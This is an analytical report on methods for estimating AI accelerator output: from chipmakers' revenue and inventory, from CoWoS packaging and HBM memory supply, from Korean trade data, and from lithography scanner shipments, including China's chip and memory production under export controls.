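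Differences in quarter length cause a smaller problem. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, 12% more than in the last one, but the next quarter is a week longer. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%.

AMD is harder to track because it combines revenue from its Instinct accelerators and server CPUs in one data-centre figure. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch estimates Instinct revenue at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, and it prices the MI325X, one of AMD's chips that year, at $10,000 to $20,000. If all the Instinct revenue came from the MI325X, it would correspond to 40,000 to 130,000 accelerators that quarter.

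### Chips made but not sold

Accelerators still in a warehouse don't appear in revenue, but the designer's balance sheet shows them as inventory. Nvidia's inventory in January 2026 was worth $21.4 billion, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in unfinished products and $8.8 billion in finished ones.

Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so an estimator has to divide the inventory's value by the manufacturing cost per chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. Reuters reported that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, so those chips account for about $2.4 billion of its finished goods inventory. Dividing that amount by a selling price of about $25,600 would give fewer than 100,000 chips.

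Removing the H200s leaves about $6.4 billion of finished goods. Epoch assumes accelerators make up 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory. If the share is 75%, and each chip cost as much as a B200 (about $6,400), there were another 740,000 accelerators. The true number is probably lower, because Epoch thinks most were B300s, which have more memory and cost more to make. Even so, Nvidia may have held more than a million finished accelerators not included in a sales count.

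Unfinished products are harder to convert, because a loose die costs much less than a nearly complete accelerator. Epoch's methodology assumes that 70% of these units have reached packaging, while its page with the 12% figure assumes half. Nvidia doesn't publish the real split.

A write-down, which a company records when its inventory loses value, can reveal chips missing from sales figures. In April 2025, the United States restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Dividing that by Epoch's estimate of the manufacturing cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave. This agreement supports the cost estimate, provided those reports didn't derive their figures from the write-down.

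Chips in inventory can also be counted twice. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X accelerators in 2025, then reversed $360 million of the write-down when it received export licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch counts the whole batch in the months when AMD probably made it, so it has to exclude the later sales. The same risk applies to Nvidia's H200s if Nvidia eventually sells them to China.

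Estimators can avoid counting ordinary stock twice by using either inventory or later sales for the same chips, but not both. Most accelerators that are unfinished at the end of December will appear in the next quarter's sales. Epoch uses those later sales for AMD and ignores AMD's unfinished inventory. For Nvidia, it used the January inventory because it did not yet have shipment figures for early 2026. Nvidia has since reported its sales for that period, so estimators can now replace much of the inventory estimate with reported revenue. They would still need to add chips that remain unsold.

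### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, but the accounts of its supplier, Broadcom, give a good indication. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue each quarter, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up about 65–70% of this and networking chips make up the rest.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, of which an estimated $8 billion to $8.5 billion came from custom accelerators. The main customers for these were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it disclosed only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. Subtracting that amount leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google, by Epoch AI's estimate. For 2025, Epoch estimates Google's spending at around $12 billion.

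The next step is to work out what Google pays per chip. Epoch estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make, then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch thinks the margin could be from 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $2,000 and $2,860 and change the number of chips estimated from a given revenue by more than 40%. Epoch's median price for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000. One research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

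The mix of generations matters even more. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 seventh-generation TPUs, or 244,000 of the cheaper v6e, which Epoch puts at a median price of $4,100. Broadcom doesn't report the mix, so Epoch relies on launch dates, press reports and conversations with experts. Google tends to switch production quickly from one generation to the next within each class of chip, which makes the mix easier to estimate.

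Epoch's TPU estimate for the first quarter of 2026 shows how these uncertainties combine. Epoch started from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its upcoming fiscal quarter. It removed 40% for networking and assigned 85% of the remainder to Google, leaving about $5.5 billion. After adjusting for the calendar, its model gives 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000, a 2.4-fold range. The starting revenue figure was also uncertain because it was a forecast.

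There is no equivalent of Broadcom's accounts for estimating output of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon designs more of the chip itself, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from the work than Broadcom does from TPUs. Epoch first estimated Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips from the size of its data centres and analysts' views of who was using them. It published an estimate of 2.5 million in early January 2026. A month later, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

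Epoch AI's original estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips was about 80% higher than the figure Amazon disclosed. To make it, Epoch had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were in the data centres Amazon built for the AI company, and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. A later version of the calculation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, and Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval. Amazon's disclosure is slightly ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running, but Epoch thinks this adds only about 10% of uncertainty. Epoch is least confident in its Amazon estimates and most confident in its Nvidia ones.

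### Cambricon's unit counts

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that uses SMIC as its foundry, publishes unit counts. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. These counts cover all of Cambricon's products, so Epoch AI had to separate the company's main data-centre accelerator, the Siyuan 590, from small "edge" chips for use in devices.

Epoch used the growth rates in the same report to calculate that Cambricon produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. It assumed that the 25,000 were Siyuan 590s and that the difference of 13,901 was edge chips. Dividing 2024 edge revenue of 6.54 million yuan by 13,901 gave a price of about 471 yuan per edge chip. At the same price, Cambricon's 2025 edge revenue implies sales of about 7,200 edge chips. Subtracting these from total 2025 sales leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

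The estimate of edge chips from production and sales is doubtful. If both totals include every product, selling 13,901 more units than it made means only that Cambricon reduced its stock by that amount, and we can't tell which chips those were. Outside analysts also estimated 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for 2024, which supports Epoch's figure for that year. For 2025, the number of Siyuan 590s would rise only from 110,000 to 117,000 even if Cambricon had sold no edge chips.

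Cambricon produced about 10,000 more units than it sold in 2025, so its production figure is better for estimating SMIC's output, and its sales figure is better for estimating how many chips customers received.

These counts can also be used to test the revenue method. Cambricon's data-centre revenue in 2025 was 6.48 billion yuan. In September 2025, press reports put the Siyuan 590's price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, which would imply sales of 81,000 to 108,000 chips, up to 27% below Epoch's count. The average price from 2024, about 46,600 yuan, would imply 139,000 chips, 26% above Epoch's count. Epoch thinks Cambricon had given ByteDance, its main customer in 2024, a steep discount. In 2025 Cambricon sold to more companies, and American restrictions on the H20 had removed a competing product.

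Any price change within 2025 would also distort the quarterly figures. Epoch divides the year's chips between quarters in proportion to revenue, so a rising price would lead it to put too many chips in the later quarters. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s and the more advanced 690s. Once Cambricon sells the 690 in large numbers, estimators will have to divide its revenue between two expensive chips as well as removing the edge chips.

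## Counting by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

Estimators who don't trust revenue and prices can count an input instead. The best two are CoWoS advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the four largest US designers used roughly 90% of each in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, assigning every CoWoS wafer to those four companies would overstate their share by only about 15%, while doing the same with advanced logic wafers would overstate it tenfold.

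### From packaging capacity to accelerators

Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes linear growth between those dates. The midpoints, 37,500 and 70,000, average 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers for 2025. The low ends give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000. Multiplying the year-end midpoint by 12 would give 840,000, which is 30% too many.

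The straight line is itself a guess. If TSMC installed most of its new machines late in the year, it packaged fewer wafers than this. The conversion to accelerators is:

accelerators = CoWoS wafers × packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield

This count doesn't need to adjust for die yield, because only tested dies reach packaging. The number of packages per wafer varies a lot between chips because it depends on the size of the interposer. The figures below come from *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the journal Joule, and assume that every package works.

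| Accelerator | Packages per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 28 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 29 |
| AMD MI200 series | 16 |
| AMD MI300 series | 12 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 14 (Morgan Stanley's estimate) |

Morgan Stanley's figure of 14 Blackwell packages per wafer looks right geometrically. Epoch estimates interposer sizes by adding up the areas of the logic dies and the HBM stacks, which measure 11 by 11 mm each. A Blackwell has two dies of 800 mm² and eight stacks, which cover about 2,570 mm². A Hopper has one such die and six stacks, which cover about 1,530 mm². An interposer 1.7 times as large, with more waste around the wafer's edge, could easily halve the count from 29 to 14. De Vries-Gao distrusted the figure of 14 because a Blackwell has two logic dies where a Hopper has one, and used seven instead. Using seven amounts to assuming that half of all Blackwell packages failed.

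Seven accelerators per wafer may have been close to right for 2024, when Nvidia and TSMC were struggling with the new version of CoWoS that Blackwell needs. De Vries-Gao allotted Blackwell 43,000 wafers that year, or 301,000 accelerators at that rate. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025 implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000. The agreement is loose, since 43,000 was an upper limit and Nvidia would have sold some of the chips packaged in December only after the quarter ended.

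In August 2026, TSMC's vice-president for advanced packaging said that packaging yields were steadily above 98% for several AI customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%* (2026). This is a company's claim about its own work, and the figure may not count failures in later tests. If it is right, an estimator who still assumes an 80% yield for current chips will undercount them by almost a fifth.

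The same executive said that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest single die, and plans to reach 14 times by 2029. At about 850 mm² per die, the current size is nearly 4,700 mm². Nine squares of that area fit on a wafer. The usual formula for gross dies gives only five, because it is an approximation meant for much smaller pieces. At 14 times the die size, no more than three squares would fit. TSMC could therefore double its wafers per month and still package fewer accelerators, although each would be much more powerful.

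### De Vries-Gao's estimate of AI's power demand

The May 2025 Joule commentary used packaging to estimate AI's electricity use, which companies also don't disclose. De Vries-Gao started from analysts' totals of 126,500 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. (Epoch's straight-line method gives 312,000 for 2024, 5% fewer.) Analysts attributed 44% of the wafers to Nvidia and 8% to AMD in 2023, and 48% and 10% in 2024.

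For 2024, Nvidia's share was about 158,000 wafers. Removing the 43,000 for Blackwell left 115,000, which at 29 per wafer is 3.3 million Hoppers. Doing this for each generation gives about 5.8 million accelerators over the two years. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply each count by the chip's rated power, which is 700 W for an H100. The total is 3.8 gigawatts.
2. Scale up for the 43% of CoWoS capacity that went to other companies, assuming that their chips use as much power per wafer. This gives 6.7 gigawatts.
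3. Add 79% for the rest of the server, which raises the two figures to 6.8 and 12.0 gigawatts.
4. Multiply by 65%, because chips don't run at full power all the time, and by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads.

The result is 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, or 46 to 82 terawatt-hours over a year. That is 11% to 20% of the electricity that the International Energy Agency estimates all data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used in 2024.

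De Vries-Gao's error bars cover only the last step, with utilisation between 55% and 75% and overheads between 10% and 30%. They leave out the uncertainty in the wafer counts, which is at least as large. JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and Epoch estimates 187,000, both around 20% higher than de Vries-Gao's figure. Scaling up for other companies is also risky, because some of their wafers may not have been for AI accelerators.

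Epoch calculates its wafer figures backwards from chip sales, so converting its 377,000 Nvidia wafers for 2025 into accelerators would only reproduce the sales estimate. An independent count has to start from TSMC's capacity and another source's estimate of which customers used it.

### From memory revenue to accelerators

For HBM, the starting point is the size of the whole market, which an estimator can calculate from one supplier:

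HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

Micron reported nearly $2 billion in HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. If Micron had 20% of the market, the whole market was worth about $10 billion that quarter, close to Epoch's estimate of $9.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

The market share must be from the same period as the revenue. JPMorgan put SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 55% in 2024, Samsung's at 40% and Micron's at 5%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025). Gray's *Korea’s Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* reports that Micron's share had reached 18% by the second quarter of 2026. Dividing Micron's HBM revenue for one quarter of 2025 by its 2024 share would give a market of $40 billion for that quarter, more than the total for the whole year.

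Estimating the HBM market from SK Hynix's figures is safer than using Micron's because SK Hynix has a larger market share. An error of one percentage point in the estimated share changes the market estimate by about 5% when using Micron's figures, but by less than 2% when using SK Hynix's. However, SK Hynix discloses HBM only as a rounded percentage of its DRAM revenue (ordinary working memory and HBM together), such as 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Epoch combines both companies' figures and checks the quarterly estimates against annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, which it considers more reliable.

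The next step is:

accelerators = HBM spending × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte)

Memory makes up about half of the B200's manufacturing cost of $6,400, which for 192 GB is roughly $17 per gigabyte. The table shows how many accelerators $1 billion of HBM would supply at that price, if no packages failed. (Real prices differ between generations of HBM.)

| Accelerator | HBM | Accelerators per $1 billion |
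|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 735,000 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 417,000 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 306,000 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 204,000 |

An estimator who still used the H100's ratio of memory to chips would count each B300 as 3.6 accelerators. The error also overstates growth. Epoch estimates that the value of Nvidia's HBM rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. If the average Nvidia chip carried twice as much memory in 2025, at the same price per gigabyte, Nvidia's chip output grew by 45%, not 190%.

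Counting stacks instead of gigabytes removes part of this problem, because the B200 and the B300 both have eight stacks, though the B300's are taller. Stacks may get shorter again. SK Hynix said on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call that making them shorter was a way to get more stacks from the same capacity. Cutting a stack from twelve layers to eight would let the same number of memory dies fill 50% more stacks.

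### Which input is scarce

A capacity figure equals output only while customers are using all of it. Epoch's estimates of the share that the four designers used show how quickly this changed:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

CoWoS was the bottleneck at the start of this period and HBM at the end. Attributing all CoWoS capacity to the four designers would have been almost exactly right in late 2024 and 19% too high a year later. The estimates for individual quarters are uncertain. In many of Epoch's simulations for the first quarter of 2025, the designers used more CoWoS than existed. The 97% figure for HBM depends on Epoch's decision to assign most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter.

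It is therefore best to calculate a chip count from each input and treat the lowest as the limit. Both inputs seem scarce in 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *'No permanent friends'* reports that HBM supply still falls short of AI demand. Testing may become a third limit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and a Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If so, finished packages could be left waiting for testers even when TSMC has spare packaging capacity and enough memory.

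### China's stock of imported memory

CoWoS figures are almost no help in estimating Huawei's chip output, because Huawei can't openly use TSMC's packaging. Memory is more useful, because Chinese companies have relied on foreign HBM and the United States has cut off the supply. It announced the export controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month.

Huawei, Baidu and others had already been buying more HBM to stockpile since early 2024, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to a source cited in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

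By Epoch's figures, 36% of the world's HBM in the fourth quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go to the four US designers. Epoch assumes that Samsung's stacks were mostly HBM2e, an older type, with 16 GB each at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. Seven million of them would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would explain half or more of the unexplained memory. The unexplained amount fell to $940 million in the next quarter.

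Still, 7 million in one month is a lot. If Samsung had 40% of the market, it sold about $3 billion of HBM that quarter, so China would have taken around half of that in December alone. That is possible if Samsung had built up stock, which it had reason to do because the press had reported on the coming controls for months. The figure may also include deliveries from earlier in the quarter.

Patel and colleagues put China's total at 13 million HBM stacks, including those from other suppliers and routes. The Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 1.6 million chips if no packages fail. At the 75% packaging yield that CSIS's sources gave, it is enough for 1.2 million.

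Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have four stacks each. For 2025 they estimated 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other Ascends. If every Ascend other than the 910Cs was a 910B, the finished chips contain about 7.9 million stacks. At a 75% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 10.5 million, leaving roughly 2.5 million of the imported stock, enough for around 240,000 more working 910Cs. Without packaging losses, about 5.1 million would be left. Other Chinese designers such as Cambricon also needed HBM, so Patel and colleagues' prediction that the imported stock would run out around the end of 2025 is plausible, but only if packaging losses were heavy.

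### CXMT's output

Once the imported stock is gone, Huawei's output depends on memory made in China or smuggled into it. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight per chip, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs before packaging losses. (They give a range up to 300,000, which would require fewer than seven stacks per chip.)

CXMT seems to have been slower than that with its most advanced memory. By August 2026, it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwells, and planned to expand in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, October 2026) put its yield at 20% to 30%. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*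 (2026), which adds that CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in testing.

CXMT's total wafer capacity is a poor guide to its output of high-bandwidth memory. It has three fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. If memory dies are as large as the stack's footprint, a wafer holds about 520 of them, enough for 65 stacks of eight. At a 25% yield, about 16 of those stacks would work. Half of CXMT's wafers would then make 29 million stacks a year, many times what anyone thinks it produces. CXMT lacks the equipment to drill connections through the dies and stack them. Other Chinese companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, are building capacity for those steps, which an outsider watching only CXMT's fabs would miss.

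CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as about 30,000 "units" a month. The plant could supply 45,000 910Cs a year if a unit is a stack, or more than 700,000 at the same 25% yield if a unit is a wafer.

Huawei probably has a source of HBM besides CXMT. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 implied about 300,000 910Cs, a fifth of Epoch's later projection for all of Huawei's accelerators. Huawei has since launched the Ascend 950PR with HBM of its own design, but hasn't said who makes the memory. Until someone identifies the maker, an estimate based on CXMT alone is a lower limit.

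### Korean trade statistics

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, which publishes its exports every month, so estimators get figures sooner than they would from company accounts. Some data providers can also separate the exports by production site. The data company Aicel put exports of "multi-chip packages" from SK Hynix's main sites at $1.29 billion for January 2025, more than double the figure for a year earlier but 30% below December's (Chiang and Strom, 2025, *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*). Three months at January's rate would be $3.9 billion, or 60% of Epoch's estimate of the world HBM market for that quarter. This is close to JPMorgan's figure of 55% for SK Hynix's share in 2024.

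The result should be slightly too high because multi-chip packages also include memory for phones and tablets (Woo, *Strong Semiconductor Exports in March... Expecting SSD Export Turnaround*). Some reports treat the category as HBM anyway. For example, a table of customs data from Wccftech (2026) labels it "MCP (HBM)".

The destination of the exports also helps, because HBM for American customers first goes to TSMC for packaging and is recorded as an export to Taiwan. Korean memory exports to Taiwan rose from about $3 billion in 2023 to $14.5 billion in 2024 and $27.1 billion in 2025, according to 自由財經's *台灣暴掃南韓記憶體！背後真相有玄機* (2026).

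These figures provide a rough check on Samsung's sales to China. If the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and Korean companies had 95% of it, they sold $17.1 billion. Even if every Korean memory chip sent to Taiwan was HBM, at least $2.6 billion of it went elsewhere. Samsung's 11.4 million stacks would have cost $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion at Epoch's prices. The two amounts are close, but this only weakly supports the sales estimate, because some of the HBM could have stayed in Korea or gone directly to other countries, and a small error in the market's size would change the remainder a lot.

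Rising prices have made export values a poor guide to volume. According to TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026), Korea's chip exports in the year to April 2026 fell 12% by weight but rose 174% in value, so their value per kilogram tripled. In Wccftech's table, the price of multi-chip packages rose 166% over the year, so the value of those exports could have grown 2.7-fold with no increase in the number of stacks. Weight is a better measure, although converting it into stacks still requires separating HBM from phone memory.

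Changes in trade routes can also distort estimates. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Korean HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan towards Malaysia. An estimator who tracked only exports to Taiwan would have inferred a fall in AI chip production that may not have happened. Korean exports also exclude Micron's HBM, which the company makes elsewhere.

### Memory and packages that don't match accelerators

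Some designers buy HBM months before they use it. Epoch assumes that HBM makes up about half of Nvidia's raw materials for accelerators. On that assumption, Nvidia had about $1.4 billion of unused HBM in January 2026, enough for 290,000 B300s. Epoch doesn't adjust for unused HBM at Google or Amazon, because it can't tell from their accounts what they or their suppliers hold.

A package that contains HBM isn't always an accelerator. Patel and colleagues describe how two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, apparently to get the memory past export controls. A count of packages with HBM would have wrongly included these as AI chips.

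TSMC's share of advanced packaging is also shrinking slightly. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports that customers who can't get enough CoWoS are turning to ASE, Amkor and UMC. Customers are also turning to Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, which puts small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full interposer, so there is no interposer wafer to count. Taiwanese analysts convert it into CoWoS-equivalent wafers and expect 40,000 to 45,000 a month in 2028, about a sixth of what they expect from TSMC by the end of that year. GlobalFoundries, however, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC, with production increasing from 2028, so adding its output to TSMC's capacity would count the same accelerators twice. Server CPUs are also taking up more advanced packaging, so the share that goes to AI accelerators may fall.

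Finally, some AI chips contain no HBM. Axera's AX8860P, which is for running models rather than training them, uses the kind of memory found in phones, and PieceMakers is developing memory that bonds directly onto the processor. Patel and colleagues think that slower memory is unsuitable for training leading models or running them on a large scale, so an HBM count is likely to miss few of the most powerful accelerators for this reason, but it could miss many chips for smaller models.

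## Inferring fab capacity from equipment shipments

Sales of chipmaking machines give an earlier signal than packaging and memory figures, which describe accelerators already in production, because a fab has to install its tools before it can process any wafers. Sales figures are most useful for China, where SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity separately and Huawei says little about its fabs.

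Estimators usually count scanners, as lithography machines are called. Few companies sell them, and every patterned layer needs at least one pass through one. The formula is:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per month × effective uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

An exposure is one pass of one wafer through a scanner. Effective uptime is the share of the month a scanner would need to complete its actual production at its rated speed. It is usually lower than the uptime toolmakers quote, which includes hours when a machine is ready but idle.

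### An EUV scanner on a 5 nm-class process

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the NXE:3800E, the company's latest widely used extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, at 220 wafers an hour. That is 37% faster than the previous model, the NXE:3600D, which therefore processes about 160 an hour. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) cites an uptime above 90% and uses 15 EUV layers per wafer as an example. At 90% uptime, one NXE:3600D could expose all 15 layers on about 7,000 wafers a month (160 wafers an hour × 730 hours × 0.9 ÷ 15 layers).

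Scanners in real fabs fall far short of that. Chen used exposure counts that ASML presented at a conference to calculate that the average EUV scanner exposed 904 wafers a day at the end of 2022. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki quotes an older ASML projection that one scanner per EUV layer would support 45,000 wafers a month.

| Basis | Exposures per scanner per month | Wafers per scanner per month at 15 exposures |
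|---|---|---|
| Rated speed and 90% uptime | 105,000 | 7,000 |
| ASML's older projection | 45,000 | 3,000 |
| Measured average, end of 2022 | 27,500 | 1,800 |

SemiAnalysis estimated that a TSMC fab with 10 EUV scanners could process about 15,000 3 nm wafers a month. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, each scanner performs about 30,000 exposures a month, which is close to the measured average and less than a third of the rated figure.

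TSMC's whole fleet gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* puts it at around 200 scanners, which could make 1.4 million wafers a month at the rated speed, or 366,000 at the measured average. TSMC's revenue implies that it actually made about 325,000 a month on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes in the fourth quarter of 2025. The second estimate is close partly by luck, because 3 nm wafers probably need more than 15 exposures and scanners have become faster since 2022.

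Maintenance explains little of the shortfall if uptime really is above 90%. Chen considers two other explanations. The scanners may be idle or used for research most of the day, since exposing 904 wafers takes less than eight hours at 120 an hour, the low end of the rated speeds. Or they may run slowly because chipmakers use a higher dose of light to avoid random defects, which takes longer. Chen's data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Scanners may also have to wait for other machines in the fab.

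Output per scanner changes over time, too. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's EUV fleet grew more than tenfold over six years while the number of wafers it processed grew more than thirtyfold, so each scanner's output roughly tripled. Output also varies by owner. AnandTech reports that TSMC estimated in 2020 that it had about 50% of the world's active EUV scanners but had processed 60% of all EUV wafers to date. By that estimate, its scanners had processed about 1.5 times as many wafers each, on average, as everyone else's.

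### An immersion scanner on a 7 nm-class process

Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying EUV scanners, so SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with immersion scanners. These use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. One pass can print the features of a 28 nm chip, but 7 nm features require multipatterning, which builds up a single layer from several passes.

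AnandTech lists the fastest DUV scanners of 2020 at 275 wafers an hour, or about 180,000 exposures a month at 90% uptime. The SemiWiki post puts actual use at 120,000 to 180,000 (midpoint 150,000), so immersion scanners seem to run much closer to their rated speed than EUV scanners do.

The number of exposures per wafer is harder to find. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs roughly 19 multipatterning masks, up to the second layer of wiring. At 19 exposures per wafer, a scanner could handle 7,900 wafers per month, but this is an upper limit because other layers also need immersion. If we assume 40 exposures for the whole process, each scanner could handle 3,750 wafers per month.

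There is little evidence from actual fabs. *Chinese semiconductor industry*, a forum thread by anonymous posters, refers to a delivery list with five immersion scanners for a fab owned by HLMC, a Chinese foundry, in 2019 and 2020. The thread puts the fab's 2021 output at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month on 28 nm and 22 nm processes, or about 5,000 per scanner. At typical speeds, a scanner could expose each of those wafers 30 times. A 28 nm process should need far fewer exposures, so other machines or a slow start probably limited the fab's output. If 7 nm wafers need twice as many exposures as these wafers, a scanner used at the same rate would process 2,500 a month.

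SMIC would therefore need between 6 and 18 immersion scanners to make 45,000 7 nm wafers a month, far fewer than ASML sells every quarter.

### What shipment records include

No public record lists which fab received each scanner. An estimator has to combine several incomplete ones:

| Record | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's results | Scanners sold by type; share of system revenue by region | How many of each type went to each region, and to which customer |
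| Other toolmakers' accounts | Revenue by country | The customer and the process the tools are for |
| Dutch and Japanese export statistics | Monthly trade by type of goods and destination | The buyer; machines built in or shipped through other countries |
| Chinese import statistics | Monthly trade by type of goods and origin | Chinese-made machines; the fab that finally uses the imports |
| SEMI's equipment billings | Total spending by region | Individual companies, fabs and machines |

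Even ASML's total unit sales are easy to misread. Its annual report lists 327 lithography systems sold in 2025, down from 418 in 2024, yet system revenue rose by 12%. The fall in units came entirely from DUV machines, while sales of EUV scanners rose from 44 to 48. ASML's *Financial Statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026) gives only the total of 79 systems, without a breakdown by type.

Sources also disagree about whether China's share of ASML's sales measures revenue or units. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026) reports that China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025, compared with 41% in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026) describes the same percentages as shares of units, which would mean that China bought 108 machines in 2025. China probably bought more than that, since it can't buy EUV scanners, which are by far the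 most expensive machines.

The third-quarter 2026 figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) give only a wide range for the number of scanners China bought. China accounted for 23% of system revenue, or about €1.9 billion. ASML's 104 non-EUV scanners brought in €4.3 billion, an average of €41 million each, so China's share would have bought 47 at the average price. But 45 of the 104 were immersion scanners, which could have cost up to €96 million each if they earned nearly all of the €4.3 billion. At that price, China's share would have bought only 20.

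Other toolmakers also have large sales, but the figures are even less specific. A US congressional committee found that five companies, including ASML, sold $38 billion of chipmaking technology to China in 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025). The US government had flagged some of the buyers as national security threats.

The same machine can also appear differently in customs data and company accounts. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes an etching chamber that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, could not export from the United States to advanced Chinese fabs but could legally sell to them from its factory in Malaysia. Customs agencies would record an export from Malaysia to China, while Lam would report revenue from China. An estimator who added up only American, Dutch and Japanese exports would miss the chamber.

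### SMIC's advanced capacity

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's output of 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips much lower, at less than 20,000 wafers a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

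A third figure comes from the bank UBS, which puts the expansion of China's "advanced" fabs at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, followed by 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes the UBS note but treats the 2025 range as China's existing capacity at 28 nm and below. UBS may also define "advanced" more broadly than Patel and colleagues do.

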